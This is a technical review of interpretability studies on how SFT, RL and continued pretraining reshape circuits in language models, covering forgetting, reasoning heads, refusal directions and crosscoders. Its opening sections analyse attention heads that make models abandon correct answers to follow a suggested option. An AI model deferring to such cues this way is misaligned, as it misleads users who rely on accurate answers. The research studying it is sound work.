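An experiment without any training gives more direct evidence that the heads already work in the base model. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before the question, and the unmodified Llama base model began to give in when prompted in chat format. Patching six heads that they had found in Meta's tuned version undid 53% of these switches, while patching random sets of six undid at most 7%. Almost all of the effect came from the writer heads.

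### Two hundred ordinary examples

A very small amount of SFT brings out the behaviour in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The model picked the suggested option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the full Tulu-3 SFT model, which trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the same eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the switches. Training on 200 examples of code had nearly as much effect on caving, although the eight heads accounted for less of it (37% to 58%).

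The shares are high partly because the researchers chose prompts on which Meta's tuned model had followed the cue. The briefly trained models also got only about half the answers right without a cue, compared with 73% for the full SFT model. But on prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue raised the probability of the suggested option about as much after 200 examples as after full SFT. So a model can start following hints in chat as a side effect of learning to act as an assistant, without anyone rewarding it for agreeing.

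The eight dialogue turns produced part of this effect without changing any weights, and the chat roles seem to be important. Gupta and colleagues rewrote the same exchanges as plain question-and-answer pairs and compared the two versions on 41 combinations of question and cue. These combinations came from only 11 questions, all of which the base model answered correctly in both versions when there was no cue. With the cue, it abandoned the correct answer on 46% of the combinations when the exchanges had chat roles and on none when they didn't.

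They also averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' activations in layer 12 and added it to the base model's activations at the last token. The base model then caved on 87% of prompts, compared with 78% for the SFT model and 18% for the base model with a random direction added. A single shift in an early layer can therefore activate heads in later layers, which is consistent with the finding that copying weights changed nothing.

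### Swapping attention between checkpoints

The RL stage strengthens the cue's effect further. Susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the suggested option, rose from DPO to the final RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the rises were significant after correction for multiple tests. The rises ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The one comparison without a rise was in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, where RL changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion version, so it is weak evidence about RL's effect at that size.

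However, the differences between models here come more from the whole training recipe than from the final RL stage. Meta's tuned Llama started from the same base model as Tulu-3-8B, but its susceptibility was 15 to 16 points lower than that of Tulu's RL checkpoint. On the same two sets of questions, RL had raised Tulu's susceptibility by only 7.5 and 5 points.

To find out how RL has this effect, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each token takes from each earlier one. They ran the DPO and RL checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded both sets of patterns. Then they ran one checkpoint again with the other's patterns in six layers just below the first reader head, leaving its weights unchanged. The share of the difference that the swap moves is

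$$M = \frac{S_{swap} - S_{own}}{S_{donor} - S_{own}},$$

where $S_{own}$ and $S_{donor}$ are the susceptibilities of the receiving and donating checkpoints, and $S_{swap}$ is that of the receiving checkpoint after the swap. Suppose susceptibility is 0.20 after DPO and 0.26 after RL, and the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.24 with the RL checkpoint's attention. Then $M$ is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67.

In the real models, with suggested-answer cues, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions in Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. Changes in where a few middle layers attend therefore account for most of the change in this behaviour. In OLMo-2, swapping only the queries transferred more than half of the difference.

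One control failed. The researchers had decided beforehand that the six chosen layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that excluded those six and the reader layers. In Tulu, two random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the chosen layers. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head and moved 0.64 to 0.68 by itself. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each pair of checkpoints, excluding all the layers tied to the circuit, and none moved as much as 0.3 in either direction.

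The effect therefore seems specific to the region around the circuit, but not to the six layers chosen in advance. Specificity to those six layers is one of thirteen preset criteria that the researchers list as unmet. They noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used to measure it, so the measurement would be worth repeating with new questions. Even so, the swap is stronger evidence than a comparison of circuits before and after RL would be, because it changes only the attention patterns and has similar effects in both directions.

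The experiments provide little evidence about the role of DPO. The only reported comparison of SFT with DPO uses Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B that had no RL stage. Its susceptibility rose by 4.9 points, which was not significant.

### How much of a circuit SFT and RL keep

Earlier work found that RL damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tests whether RL also preserves more of an existing circuit, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on science questions.

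They found the circuits with learned masks, much like the component masking in the box study. Each mask blends one attention head's output on the original question with its output on an altered one, for instance with a different molecule or with the answer options swapped. The circuit consists of the heads with masks near 1, whose altered output is needed to change the answer. They learned the masks separately for each version of the model.

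| Version | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Share of original circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before science training | 297 | 51.6% | – | – |
| SFT | 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 46% |
| RL | 296 | 51.4% | 68% | 51% |

The last column follows from the sizes of the circuits. A random set with 46.0% of the model's heads would, on average, include 46% of the original circuit. SFT therefore kept only about 6 percentage points more of the circuit than expected by chance, and RL about 17 more. Correcting for chance in the same way as for the Jaccard index gives 0.11 for SFT and 0.34 for RL. RL still kept more of the original circuit than SFT, but both resulting circuits resemble the original much less than the raw percentages suggest.

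It isn't clear how much of the turnover comes from the training, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report a second set of masks for the unchanged model. When a circuit includes half of all heads, many of them probably make little difference to the answer, and a second search of the same model could easily choose others. The retention figures also vary within the paper. A graph of two passes through the training data ends at 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL, rather than 52% and 68%.

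Another difficulty is that, according to the method section, the RL model started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. If SFT really removed almost half of the circuit, RL must have restored some of it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL can restore heads, because retention rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second pass, but a rise that small could just as well be noise in the masks. The graph also starts both methods at 100%, although an RL run that began from the SFT model should start at that model's level.

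SFT learned the new task faster than RL, so the researchers compared versions with similar scores on the science questions. At low scores the two methods kept similar shares of the circuit, but at the highest scores RL kept 15.8 points more. A smaller overall change in output can't explain this result, because the RL model's predictions had moved further from the original model's than the SFT model's had, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison covers only one model and one training task. An RL run that starts from the original model would be a more useful next experiment than another benchmark.

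### New heads in reasoning models

A different set of experiments emphasises what training adds. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those of versions trained to reason in this way. Some of these had learned by SFT on worked solutions. In a related model from DeepSeek, the solutions came from a much larger model, a procedure known as distillation. Others had learned by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each problem, here 16, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

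$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

$R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Park and colleagues extracted circuits with EAP-IG on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The original model's circuit had 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32 heads and SFT added 34, while the two GRPO runs added 19 and 20. About two thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit after distillation. That implies a Jaccard index of about 0.42 (37/88) between the two circuits, but there is no re-extraction baseline to compare it with.

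During SFT, new heads accumulated and mostly stayed, with about half appearing in the first 100 steps, whereas during GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues describe GRPO as a search for a small number of useful heads. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO also brought in many heads after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that this model started out worse at mathematics and had more to learn, which would fit the larger changes that other researchers found on tasks with low starting accuracy. The learning rate may also have contributed to the difference between SFT and GRPO, since it was 40 times higher for SFT than for the main GRPO run on Qwen.

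A more basic problem with calling these heads new is that the models were compared on different text as well as with different weights. The original model's prompts included the start of an answer in its own style, while the reasoning models' prompts included the start of a reasoning trace. Text alone can change the circuit. In another experiment in the same study, using a prompt switch to turn off reasoning in Qwen3-8B brought many more heads into the circuit, even though the weights were identical. Some of the "new" heads might therefore already be active in the original model when it reads a reasoning trace. Running the original model on the same traces would settle this.

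The ablations don't settle whether the heads specialise in reasoning either. The table shows the percentage of problems two distilled models solved after the researchers set five to ten heads to zero. AMC is an easier mathematics competition.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
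| Heads specific to the original model | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. In the larger model, removing the new heads improved the AIME score. The largest drop was in the SFT version of the experiment, where removing about ten new heads reduced accuracy on another set of math problems from 56% to 0.1%. But removing trivia heads from the small distilled model was just as destructive, so a collapse in accuracy doesn't show what the removed heads do. Removing a head by setting its output to zero is also a harsh intervention. In a pilot that used average outputs instead, removing either new or original heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

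### Stronger and more even edges after RL

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores of all edges at once instead of looking for particular heads. Its nodes are each layer's entire attention block and entire MLP. The paper compared four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters per model. Each pair consists of an SFT model and a version trained further from it.

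They used first-order attribution to estimate how removing each edge would affect the model's error in predicting its own answer. To make the pairs comparable, they kept only problems that both models solved with answers of similar length. This avoids the trouble with the arithmetic study, where the early circuits partly reflected wrong answers. Three statistics then describe the edge scores:

- Activation intensity is the average absolute score.
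- Entropy is higher when the scores spread over many values instead of clustering around one.
- Kurtosis is higher when a few edges have extreme scores.

The table shows results for three pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The results cover the longest stretch of each answer that the researchers analysed. PPO is an older form of RL than GRPO.

| Pair and further training | Intensity (×10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
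|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

Intensity rose by 13% and 20% after RL but hardly changed after DPO. The fourth pair, a distilled Qwen model trained further with GRPO, showed the same pattern as the other RL models on the shorter stretches that fitted in memory. Results on the other datasets were mostly similar, with exceptions mainly when the researchers analysed only the first few per cent of an answer. On a set of college problems, DPO slightly reduced entropy for longer stretches.

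Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL engages more pathways and makes their use more varied. They attribute this to sampling. In PPO and GRPO, the model learns from new answers it generates during training, while in DPO it learns from a mostly fixed set of answer pairs. When they changed how randomly the model sampled during RL, the results changed in the direction they expected.

The results could have simpler explanations. Attribution multiplies an output by a gradient, so anything that makes the model's error more sensitive overall will raise the average score, even if the model uses no new pathway. The fall in kurtosis and the rise in entropy probably reflect the same change, since a few extreme scores raise kurtosis and also stretch the scale, which makes almost all the other edges look alike and lowers entropy. The evidence on DPO comes from a single pair of models, whose base model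 and training data differ from those of the other pairs. No pair used extra SFT in place of RL, a comparison that would show whether any further training has the same effect.

The larger limitation in judging whether a dependency graph survives is that these statistics don't depend on which edge has which score. Shuffling the scores among the edges would destroy the graph but leave all three statistics unchanged. The statistics could also change a good deal while the most important edges stay the same.

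### Different methods from the same base model

A study can separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its place in a sequence only if every method starts from the same model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) did this for refusals of harmful requests. It trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first give reasons for the decision, and ORPO, which trains a model to imitate preferred answers and makes rejected ones less likely in the same step.

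The training method affected how the models computed a refusal. In all three models, the activation direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was more similar between ordinary SFT and ORPO than between either of them and SFT with reasons. Adding reasons to the training answers thus changed this direction more than adding preferences did. The effect on the circuits varied more between models. In Llama, attention heads were most important after ordinary SFT and MLPs after the other two methods, while in Qwen MLPs were most important after all three.

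Differences in training data weaken the comparison with ORPO. Both kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 because it needs pairs of answers. Nguyen and colleagues also resampled the test prompts to check how stable their rankings of parts by importance were. The rank correlation ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 in Qwen. In Gemma it was 0.93 for SFT with reasons but only 0.45 for ordinary SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, partly because many parts in those last two models had similar effects. A different ranking in either of them is therefore weak evidence that the training methods produced different circuits.

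## Continued pretraining and the loss of old facts

Continued pretraining can make a model worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. When a model stops giving an old answer, the structure that produced the answer may be gone, or it may be intact but no longer determine the output.

### Heads that change roles during pretraining

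Original pretraining is a useful comparison, because the model sees the same kind of text throughout. Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens. To show that the algorithm for the John-and-Mary task outlasted the heads carrying it out, they first worked out the algorithm at the end of training:

1. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred before. In larger models, duplicate-token heads also do this.
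2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name-mover heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

They then tested the three steps at earlier checkpoints in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they chose the heads afresh, keeping those that scored above 10% on a test for their type and whose ablation hurt performance. For each step, they used path patching to measure the effect of ablating the chosen heads as a percentage of the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same receivers. If ablating everything before the name movers lowers the preference for the right name by 4, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 3, the score for that step is 75%. The scores generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for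 the last step, even as heads swapped roles.

Choosing heads by what they do lets the test track an algorithm that moves from one head to another. But the score is a share of the total effect, so it wouldn't change if all the effects halved. The tests also began only once the circuit contained every type of head. The result therefore shows that these steps continued to account for most of the effect, though smaller changes could still have occurred.

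The sets of nodes changed more than the algorithm did. They fluctuated most in the two smallest models, and the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training. It isn't clear how much of this is sampling noise without a baseline for how much the sets differ when they are extracted again from the same checkpoint.

### An old circuit in later checkpoints

Changing the training text might disturb a circuit more. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracked knowledge circuits during continual pretraining. These circuits are subgraphs that can reproduce the model's answers about a particular domain of facts. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, applied this approach to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained it for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages that mention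 100 chosen people and places. They applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices.

After each epoch, Mousavi and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the 50,000 strongest edges for prompts like "The name of the current head of state of France is". That is about 13% of the model's edges, so two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of 0.07. The team reports that most of the original edges were gone after one epoch, which implies an overlap below a third, and that the overlap kept falling. They conclude that training repeatedly rewrites the pathways for recall, and that this explains why new facts don't stay learned.

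Another of their results suggests the opposite. They took the circuits from the base model, from epoch 7 (when the model recalled the most) and from the end of training, and ran each one inside the later checkpoints. They counted how often the right token was among the ten most likely. The base model's circuit did best in the last epochs, when it overlapped little with the newly extracted circuits.

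If this holds, the original edges could still work after dropping out of the top 50,000. Training may have improved what they carry while making other edges even stronger, or the model may have many interchangeable routes, as Pythia did in the copying experiment. In either case, the fall in overlap would not show that training had overwritten the old pathway, and a map of the base model could still be usable.

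Both results are tentative. There were only 16 prompts, so a single answer changes the score by about six percentage points. A place in the top ten is a lenient standard, and the comparison doesn't include random circuits of the same size. Five repeated extractions gave almost identical results, but they apparently used the same prompts, so they don't measure how much the circuit would vary with different prompts.

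The prompts are also a weak test of new knowledge. Most of the expected answers are leaders who had been in office for years, such as Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping. The expected leaders of the United States, Poland and Ireland took office only after 2 January 2025, when the researchers downloaded the training pages.

Recall was steadier than the circuits. With ordinary LoRA, the model's average score on questions about the 100 people and places rose from 30% to 40% by epoch 4 and was still 40% at epochs 6, 8 and 10, though the model kept gaining some correct answers and losing others. The clearest loss came when Mousavi and colleagues trained the model for 100 epochs on just the main page for each person or place. Recall peaked at 37% to 38% in epochs 3 to 5, then fell to 20% to 23%, well below where it started. They don't report circuits for this longer run, where that data would be most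 informative.

### Further training in Japanese

Continued training can also change which parts of the network a task depends on. Fukasawa (2026), in *日本語追加学習はLLMの内部表現をロバストにするか* (roughly, "Does additional Japanese training make an LLM's internal representations robust?"), compared Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b with a version trained further on Japanese text. The task was to work out which of 107 online communities a Japanese post came from. After three epochs of fine-tuning on this task, the two models scored almost the same, 84.2 for the Japanese version and 83.5 for the other.

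Fukasawa patched each layer's attention block and MLP at the last token and kept the blocks that changed the score for the right community by at least 1% of the gap between two posts. This left 28 blocks across all the layers of the Japanese version, but only 13 in the original, all from layer 16 upwards. Fukasawa infers that Japanese training spreads the computation over more of the network.

However, keeping only the selected blocks left about a tenth of the full accuracy or less, and removing them lowered accuracy by less than a tenth, so they are not circuits in the sense of being enough to do the task. The total effect was also 2.3 times as large in the Japanese version as in the original, so more of its blocks would pass a fixed threshold even if the pattern across layers were the same. The difference in depth is harder to explain this way, since early and middle layers accounted for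 42% of the total effect in the Japanese version and about 4% in the original. Fine-tuning each model again with a different random seed would show how much of that difference comes from the Japanese training.

### Circuits for invented concepts

A model usually knows something about a real subject before the experiment starts. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this by taking facts about real concepts, such as what a dog can do, and giving the concepts made-up names. They taught GPT-2 Large 1,000 of the renamed concepts and then trained it on biographies of fictional people, which made it forget some of what it had learned.

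For each of 500 concepts, they extracted the smallest circuit that kept 70% of the model's performance. They described its shape with four measures:

- Density is the share of possible edges that the circuit contains.
- The average k-core is higher when more of the nodes belong to a tightly connected core.
- Global efficiency is higher when short paths connect the nodes.
- The spread of eigenvector centrality is higher when a few hubs dominate.

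Concepts with higher values on these measures tended to be learned more strongly and forgotten more strongly. The rank correlations were 0.41 to 0.45 for learning and 0.43 to 0.46 for forgetting. For random graphs, they were below 0.08 in absolute value. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. The correlations with density were somewhat weaker, at 0.33 to 0.42, in three other models with up to eight billion parameters.

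Yao and colleagues suggest that dense circuits with strong hubs help a model learn a concept but make that concept easier to disrupt. But part of this pattern follows from how learning and forgetting are defined. Let $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the right answer's score before training, after learning the concepts, and after training on the biographies. Learning is $s_1 - s_0$ and forgetting is $s_1 - s_2$, so a concept with an unusually high $s_1$ tends to rank high on both. Any measure that correlates with $s_1$ will then correlate with both.

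During the second stage, density rose briefly and then declined. Density can't show whether the old edges survived, and neither can the edge statistics that Zhang and colleagues compared before and after RL.

Similar concepts interfered with each other. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 0.575 when it learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, and 0.759 when it learned the concept with the 100 least similar ones. Circuits for similar concepts overlapped more, so the interference may come from their use of the same edges, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was much smaller (0.851 against 0.867). A stricter version with 20 concepts in each group produced a clearer gap, mainly because the model learned more slowly alongside similar concepts.

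Yao and colleagues also tested whether density can help prevent forgetting. They taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts and then trained it on the biographies, this time mixing in material on some of the earlier concepts. The table shows percentage accuracy on the earlier facts for three ways of choosing what to replay.

| Concepts replayed | Random | Largest gradients | Densest circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
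| None | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 11.8 | 15.2 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 81.9 | 86.5 |

Choosing concepts by density worked best, though the comparison doesn't include the simpler rule of choosing those with a high $s_1$. Replaying a random 1% of the concepts raised accuracy by ten percentage points, so most of the gain must have been in facts that the model never saw again. Much of what the biographies damaged was apparently common to many facts.

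### Forgetting that reverses itself

In some cases, the model still has the facts it appears to have forgotten. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that reflects lost task alignment rather than lost knowledge. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during training substantially reduced this forgetting. This resembles cases where fine-tuning leaves an ability intact but adds a wrapper around it.

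Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old facts come back without replay. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. A small transformer learned 2,000 people in set A, whose answers came from one half, and 2,000 in set B, whose answers came from the other. The researchers then trained it only on 500 new people whose answers came from B's half.

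In a version of the transformer with MLPs, recall of set A collapsed to 53% within 30 steps, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined to 75%. Recall of set B barely changed during the collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 97% of the facts in set A. It had kept the order of the old answers but now ranked answers from the other half above them.

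### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model, an associative memory with two weight matrices. Each fact $i$ has a key, a vector that stands for the question:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is random and specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In the transformer, the common part would come from asking about every person's birthplace in similar words. The memory turns the key into a hidden state $h_i = W_1 k_i$ and then into probabilities for the answers:

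$$p_i = \text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{RMS}(h_i)).$$

RMS normalisation rescales every hidden state to the same length. Transformers contain similar steps.

When the memory learns a new fact $b$, training changes $W_1$ to reduce that fact's error. This also moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two keys. The random parts of the keys are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is close to $\alpha$ for every pair. The old hidden state therefore moves at a rate of approximately

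$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B,$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error gradient of the new facts at their hidden states. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old hidden states shift in the same direction.

The direction matters because every new answer is in B's half, while the model at first spreads its guesses over both halves. Correcting each error therefore raises the scores in B's half relative to those in A's. For example, an old fact's right answer might have a score of 5, the next-best answer in A's half 4, and the best answer in B's half 3. If the shift adds 3 to every answer in B's half, the best of them rises to 6 and beats the right answer. But the right answer still has the highest score in A's half, so undoing the shift would put it back in first place.

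### How normalisation reverses the shift

Let $s$ be the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the length of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact. Palit and colleagues derive this approximate rate of change:

$$\dot{s} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\bar{\gamma}_{sh} - s\bar{\gamma}_{ind})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. The shared margin $\bar{\gamma}_{sh}$ measures how much the common direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and the individual margin $\bar{\gamma}_{ind}$ measures the same for the fact-specific parts. The sign of the bracket determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

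At first, the common direction helps by moving predictions into B's half. Once they are there, it can't distinguish the right answer from the others, so $\bar{\gamma}_{sh}$ falls to nearly zero. The fact-specific parts still point to wrong answers, which makes $\bar{\gamma}_{ind}$ negative. Because normalisation fixes the total length, a longer shift makes these misleading parts smaller. With $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 2$, for example, the specific part makes up only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 45%, of the normalised length. Weakening the wrong guesses reduces the error, so the shift keeps growing.

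As the model learns the new facts one by one, their specific parts begin to point to the right answers, so $\bar{\gamma}_{ind}$ becomes positive. The shift now masks useful information, and training shortens it. In the example, with $\bar{\gamma}_{sh}$ at zero, the bracket changes from +1 to −1 when $\bar{\gamma}_{ind}$ goes from −0.5 to +0.5. The old facts share the shift, so they become readable again even though the new training data doesn't include them. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $\dot{s} = \alpha\bar{\gamma}_{sh}$, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never recovered.

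In the equation, the end of the collapse depends on how many of the new facts the model has learned, not on the number of training steps. Palit and colleagues checked this in the transformer without MLPs by varying the learning rate and batch size. The lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That share was higher when there were fewer new people to learn.

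### Lost access and erosion

Removing the part of the change in $W_1$ that acts on $\mu$ restores the hidden facts but not the damaged ones. When recall was lowest, the simple memory recalled 17% of set A, and removing this part raised recall to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the memory recalled 55% as trained and 91% with the part removed, so 36 of the 45 missing percentage points were still due to loss of access and 9 to erosion.

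Erosion comes from the small random overlaps between individual keys. Each old hidden state drifts towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys, and nothing in the equations pulls it back. Palit and colleagues prevented the collapse by blocking the common shift throughout training, but this did not improve recall of the old facts in the long run. After 5,000 steps, recall was 45%, compared with 51% without the block.

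The model doesn't regain full access to the old facts, because the force that shortens the shift fades as the errors on the new facts vanish, and because $W_2$ keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Freezing $W_2$ raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

These experiments suggest how a dependency graph could survive a collapse in recall, although they didn't extract circuits. In the transformer with MLPs, restoring the old query and key weights removed only 3% of the common shift, while restoring the MLPs removed 46% and restoring the attention value and output weights removed 47%. The heads' outputs had changed much more than their attention patterns. A circuit search that compares the scores of two old answers might miss the problem, because a shift that favours B's half of the answers changes the scores of both answers in A's half equally.

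### Removing one direction from each update

A real language model doesn't have such neatly divided answers. Palit and colleagues therefore tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 facts, of which it knew 87%. They then trained it on new facts whose answers never began with the same token as an old answer. One run used facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and another used facts about real products and their manufacturers.

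To find the common shift, they took the difference between each weight matrix before and after training and removed its top singular direction, the rank-one matrix that captures more of the change than any other. They did this for all 112 attention and MLP matrices, without retraining the model.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
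|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Invented people | 400 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Real products | 80 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Real products | 400 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Much of the old knowledge was evidently still in the weights, since deleting part of an update can't add about 300 facts to the model. Removing a random rank-one matrix of the same size changed nothing, but this is a weak control because a random direction has little to do with the model's activations. Removing the second-strongest direction would be a stricter test.

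The edit also removes much of what the model has just learned, so it might only return the model to an earlier point in training. To check this, the researchers compared edited models with earlier checkpoints that had the same accuracy on the new facts. For products, when both had 34% accuracy on the new facts, the edited model had 88% accuracy on the old facts and the earlier checkpoint had 73%. The edit therefore does more than undo recent training, but it is more useful for testing what survives than as a practical remedy.

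Recall of the old facts partly recovered during training on facts about invented people, but kept falling during training on facts about real products. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to the shared margin. They argue that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common direction remains useful and there is no training pressure to shorten the shift. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

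### When features fade

Some forgetting may leave less to recover. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as a change in individual features, each represented by a vector $\phi_i$ in a layer's activations. Training can rotate this vector or change its length. They measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^\top\phi_j)^2}.$$

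A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. If two features of length 1 overlap with a cosine of 0.6, each has a capacity of 0.74. If one of them then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.41, and later layers can't restore the information lost in the noise. But if a feature keeps its full capacity and only changes direction, the later layers still read from the old direction, and adjusting them can fix the problem. The common shift in Palit and colleagues' experiments is closer to this recoverable kind of forgetting.

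Masip and colleagues looked for both kinds in a small image transformer that learned ten classes of photograph, two at a time. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a tool that finds a shared set of features in several versions of a network. They built new output classifiers that read each feature from its current direction. This restored accuracy on the first pair of classes but barely helped with the others, so they conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

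This is weaker evidence of loss than the OLMo edit is of survival, because a hand-built classifier can fail even when the information is still present, and the crosscoder only approximates the network's features. The result also concerns the layer just before the output. In the two earlier layers examined, features gained capacity as the network learned new classes.

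## Comparing learned features before and after fine-tuning

Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to track features through the training of an image network. Researchers at Anthropic had developed crosscoders for language models, partly to separate the few things fine-tuning changes from the many it leaves unchanged. The nodes in such a comparison are features, and each can be spread over many neurons and attention heads.

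### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to copy a model's activations through a bottleneck. Its encoder turns an activation vector into tens of thousands of numbers, of which only about a hundred can be non-zero at once. Its decoder multiplies each number by its own learned direction and adds up the results. Because so few numbers can be non-zero, each direction tends to correspond to one recognisable property of the text, such as Python code. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

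Two SAEs trained separately are hard to match up, because chance affects which features each one learns. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, therefore trained one dictionary on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations $h^{base}$ and $h^{tuned}$ into a single activation $f_i$ for each feature. Each model has its own decoder direction, $d_i^{base}$ or $d_i^{tuned}$. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

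$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{tuned} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{tuned},$$

and training minimises

$$\|h^{base}-\hat{h}^{base}\|^2 + \|h^{tuned}-\hat{h}^{tuned}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{tuned}\|\big).$$

The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive. After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions indicate which model uses it. The relative decoder norm is

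$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{base}\|}{\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{tuned}\|}.$$

If both directions have length 1, $R_i$ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the base direction has length 1 and the tuned one has length 0, $R_i$ is 1 and the feature is base-only. A tuned-only feature has an $R_i$ of 0.

Lindsey and colleagues compared features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Out of a million features, they found between four and five thousand specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses the concepts behind the few thousand exceptions in a new way.

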